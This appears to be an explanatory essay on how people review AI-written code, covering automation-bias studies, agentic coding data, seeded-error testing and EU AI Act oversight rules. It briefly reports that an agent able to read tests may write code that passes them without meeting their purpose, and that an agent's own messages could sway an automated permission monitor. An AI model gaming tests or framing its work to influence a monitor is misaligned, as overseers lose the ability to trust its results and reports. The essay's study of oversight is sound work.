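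In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they read code. People had written all the code, but some of it was labelled as AI. Participants looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The study did not count the faults they found, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful.

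### What an AI reviewer adds

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared 29 professional developers working unaided with the same group working from a review by GPT-4. The researchers had planted faults in small programs, and GPT-4's reviews reported 42% of them on average. Developers found a median of 50% of the faults with these reviews, the same as without them. They would have reached about 71% if they had kept the faults GPT-4 reported and found half of the rest.

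The developers kept most of GPT-4's comments and tended to stay near the lines it had flagged. Across all the reviews, they commented on 371 different lines with GPT-4's help and 484 without it. The AI apparently replaced part of their search rather than adding to it. The sample was small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's effect on the odds of finding a fault runs from about halving them to about doubling them.

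The same experiment also supports relying on a better AI. When the researchers gave developers a review that listed every planted fault and told them an AI had written it, the developers usually reported every fault, so passive reviewers do little harm if the AI misses nothing. For an AI that does miss faults, the researchers suggest showing its review later in the process, as in a human-first design.

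Developers may not welcome that. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred an AI review shown upfront to one they had to request. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

AI suggestions can also create work for reviewers. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes trials of a tool that wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches too, so the team collapsed the patches in the reviewer's view. Hiding AI output until someone asks for it is evidently not hard.

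AI review tools differ widely in how much their comments improve the code. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), programmers changed their code after 60% of valid human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments. Those tools are now old, and programmers can ignore correct comments.

### Why the reviewer can't do the task first

A radiologist can spend a few minutes reading an X-ray before seeing the AI's answer. If the refund feature would take the engineer eight hours and the agent one, writing it herself first and then reviewing the agent's version would take longer than working without the agent. The two versions would also be harder to compare than two diagnoses, because two correct programs may differ in almost every line.

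A person who approves an AI agent's work has usually made few of the detailed choices herself. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. She can still decide independently what the result has to achieve.

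### Criteria written in advance

Before the agent starts, the engineer could write down that no customer may get back more than they paid, that a request sent twice must produce only one refund, and that old orders must still work. She can turn these requirements into automated tests. Her standard for a good result is then independent of the agent's solution, although her judgment of the code is not.

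The evidence that this improves review is mostly indirect. Of the 32 participants in the eye-tracking study, 14 used the prompt that had supposedly produced the labelled code, and seven of those treated it as a requirement to check the code against. People will evidently use a written standard if they have one, but the study doesn't show that it helps them catch more faults. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may find it easier to object before the agent has done the work, or they may reject a plan just to adjust a detail.

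Anthropic's analysis of sessions also rated users' expertise, partly by how precisely they framed the task and what they asked the agent to verify. Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. However, verified success requires evidence such as passing tests, so sessions in which users ask for tests are more likely to qualify even if the resulting programs are no better.

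The best support still comes from human-first experiments in other fields, such as the one in which trainee teachers who answered first were harder to mislead. Those teachers answered the whole question, whereas criteria cover only what their author thought of. If the engineer forgets about refunds in foreign currencies, her tests will miss them. An agent that can read the tests may also write code that passes them without meeting their purpose, so she should hide some of them from it.

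### Reading the changes before the summary

An agent's summary is usually right, which makes its errors easy to miss. *Between the Commits* (2026) assessed what coding agents wrote while developing a program built entirely by AI. About 94% of their checkable factual statements and about 80% of their proposed fixes were accurate. Roughly one response in four or five contained an error.

Anthropic's automated check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own messages or the output of its tools. Anthropic found that adding those two made the check worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised. It suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the decision by how it frames its work. The test didn't separate the effects of the two kinds of text, and the reviewer was a model, so the result is only suggestive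 about people. The fact-checkers who were misled by an AI's reasoning and verdict, but not by its evidence alone, are a closer comparison, though they were not reading code.

Going through 40 files without a guide would be slow. The engineer could read her original request and the changes, write two lines on what the changes do and what could go wrong, and only then open the summary. She could then look more closely wherever the summary doesn't match her notes. Duma and colleagues cite research by Gong and colleagues in which agents' pull requests took longer to merge, and were less likely to be accepted, when the description did not match the changes. Reviewers may therefore already notice some mismatches.

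### Blind samples and planted faults

A team can also have a second engineer review a random sample of merged changes without seeing the summary, the AI reviewer's comments or the first person's decision. She still has to see the agent's code. For a few small tasks, she could instead write her own version from the original request, run both programs on the same inputs and investigate any differences in the results. This is close to blind double analysis, and the case for it comes from medicine and forensic science.

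Small samples provide little information about rare faults. If 3% of changes contain a serious fault and the second reviewer detects half of them, the reviewer will find none in a sample of 20 about three-quarters of the time, and none in a sample of 100 about a fifth of the time. Sampling can be used to estimate how well review works, but it is a poor way to stop individual faults. Yu and colleagues propose checking long runs of approvals by the same person and rotating reviewers, but they did not test either idea. The evidence that periods of unaided work restore attention is mixed.

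Seeded errors measure attention more directly. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can be done with permission prompts, and it was safe because only the displayed text changed. Airport security has long used a similar method: software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Planting a fault in code is riskier because someone has to make sure it never reaches customers.

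A team that plants 50 dangerous prompts could detect a serious problem, but not a modest improvement the following month. The result also wouldn't show whether the same engineers would notice a subtle mistake in a refund calculation.

Past failures make more realistic tests. OpenAI describes how its customer Datadog reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to real incidents and ran an AI reviewer on them. A company could give the same pull requests to engineers who don't remember them and compare which problems they catch with and without the AI's comments.

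### What European law asks

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues treats automation bias as part of the risk to human autonomy. It says early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust AI output without enough scrutiny. European Union law also addresses this concern.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

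Requiring reviewers to be aware of over-reliance is a modest demand, and the fact-checkers in the DeepMind study over-relied on the AI despite on-screen warnings. Article 14 does not specify whether the person or the AI should judge first, so showing the AI's judgment first does not in itself breach it. The article also covers only high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and some policing, so an agent that adds a refund feature to an online shop would normally fall outside it.

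The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Separate verification is not necessarily blind. Both people can see the match that the system proposed, and the article does not expressly require the first person's conclusion to be hidden from the second. If each person would accept 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, they will both accept 9% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they will both accept 15%.

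These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 and an amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification, from 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026).

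The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards on how providers can comply. The draft guidelines that Paul, Weiss describes cover which systems count as high-risk and what providers must disclose. They do not cover how a provider should show that its reviewers can resist automation bias, which a test with seeded errors could measure.
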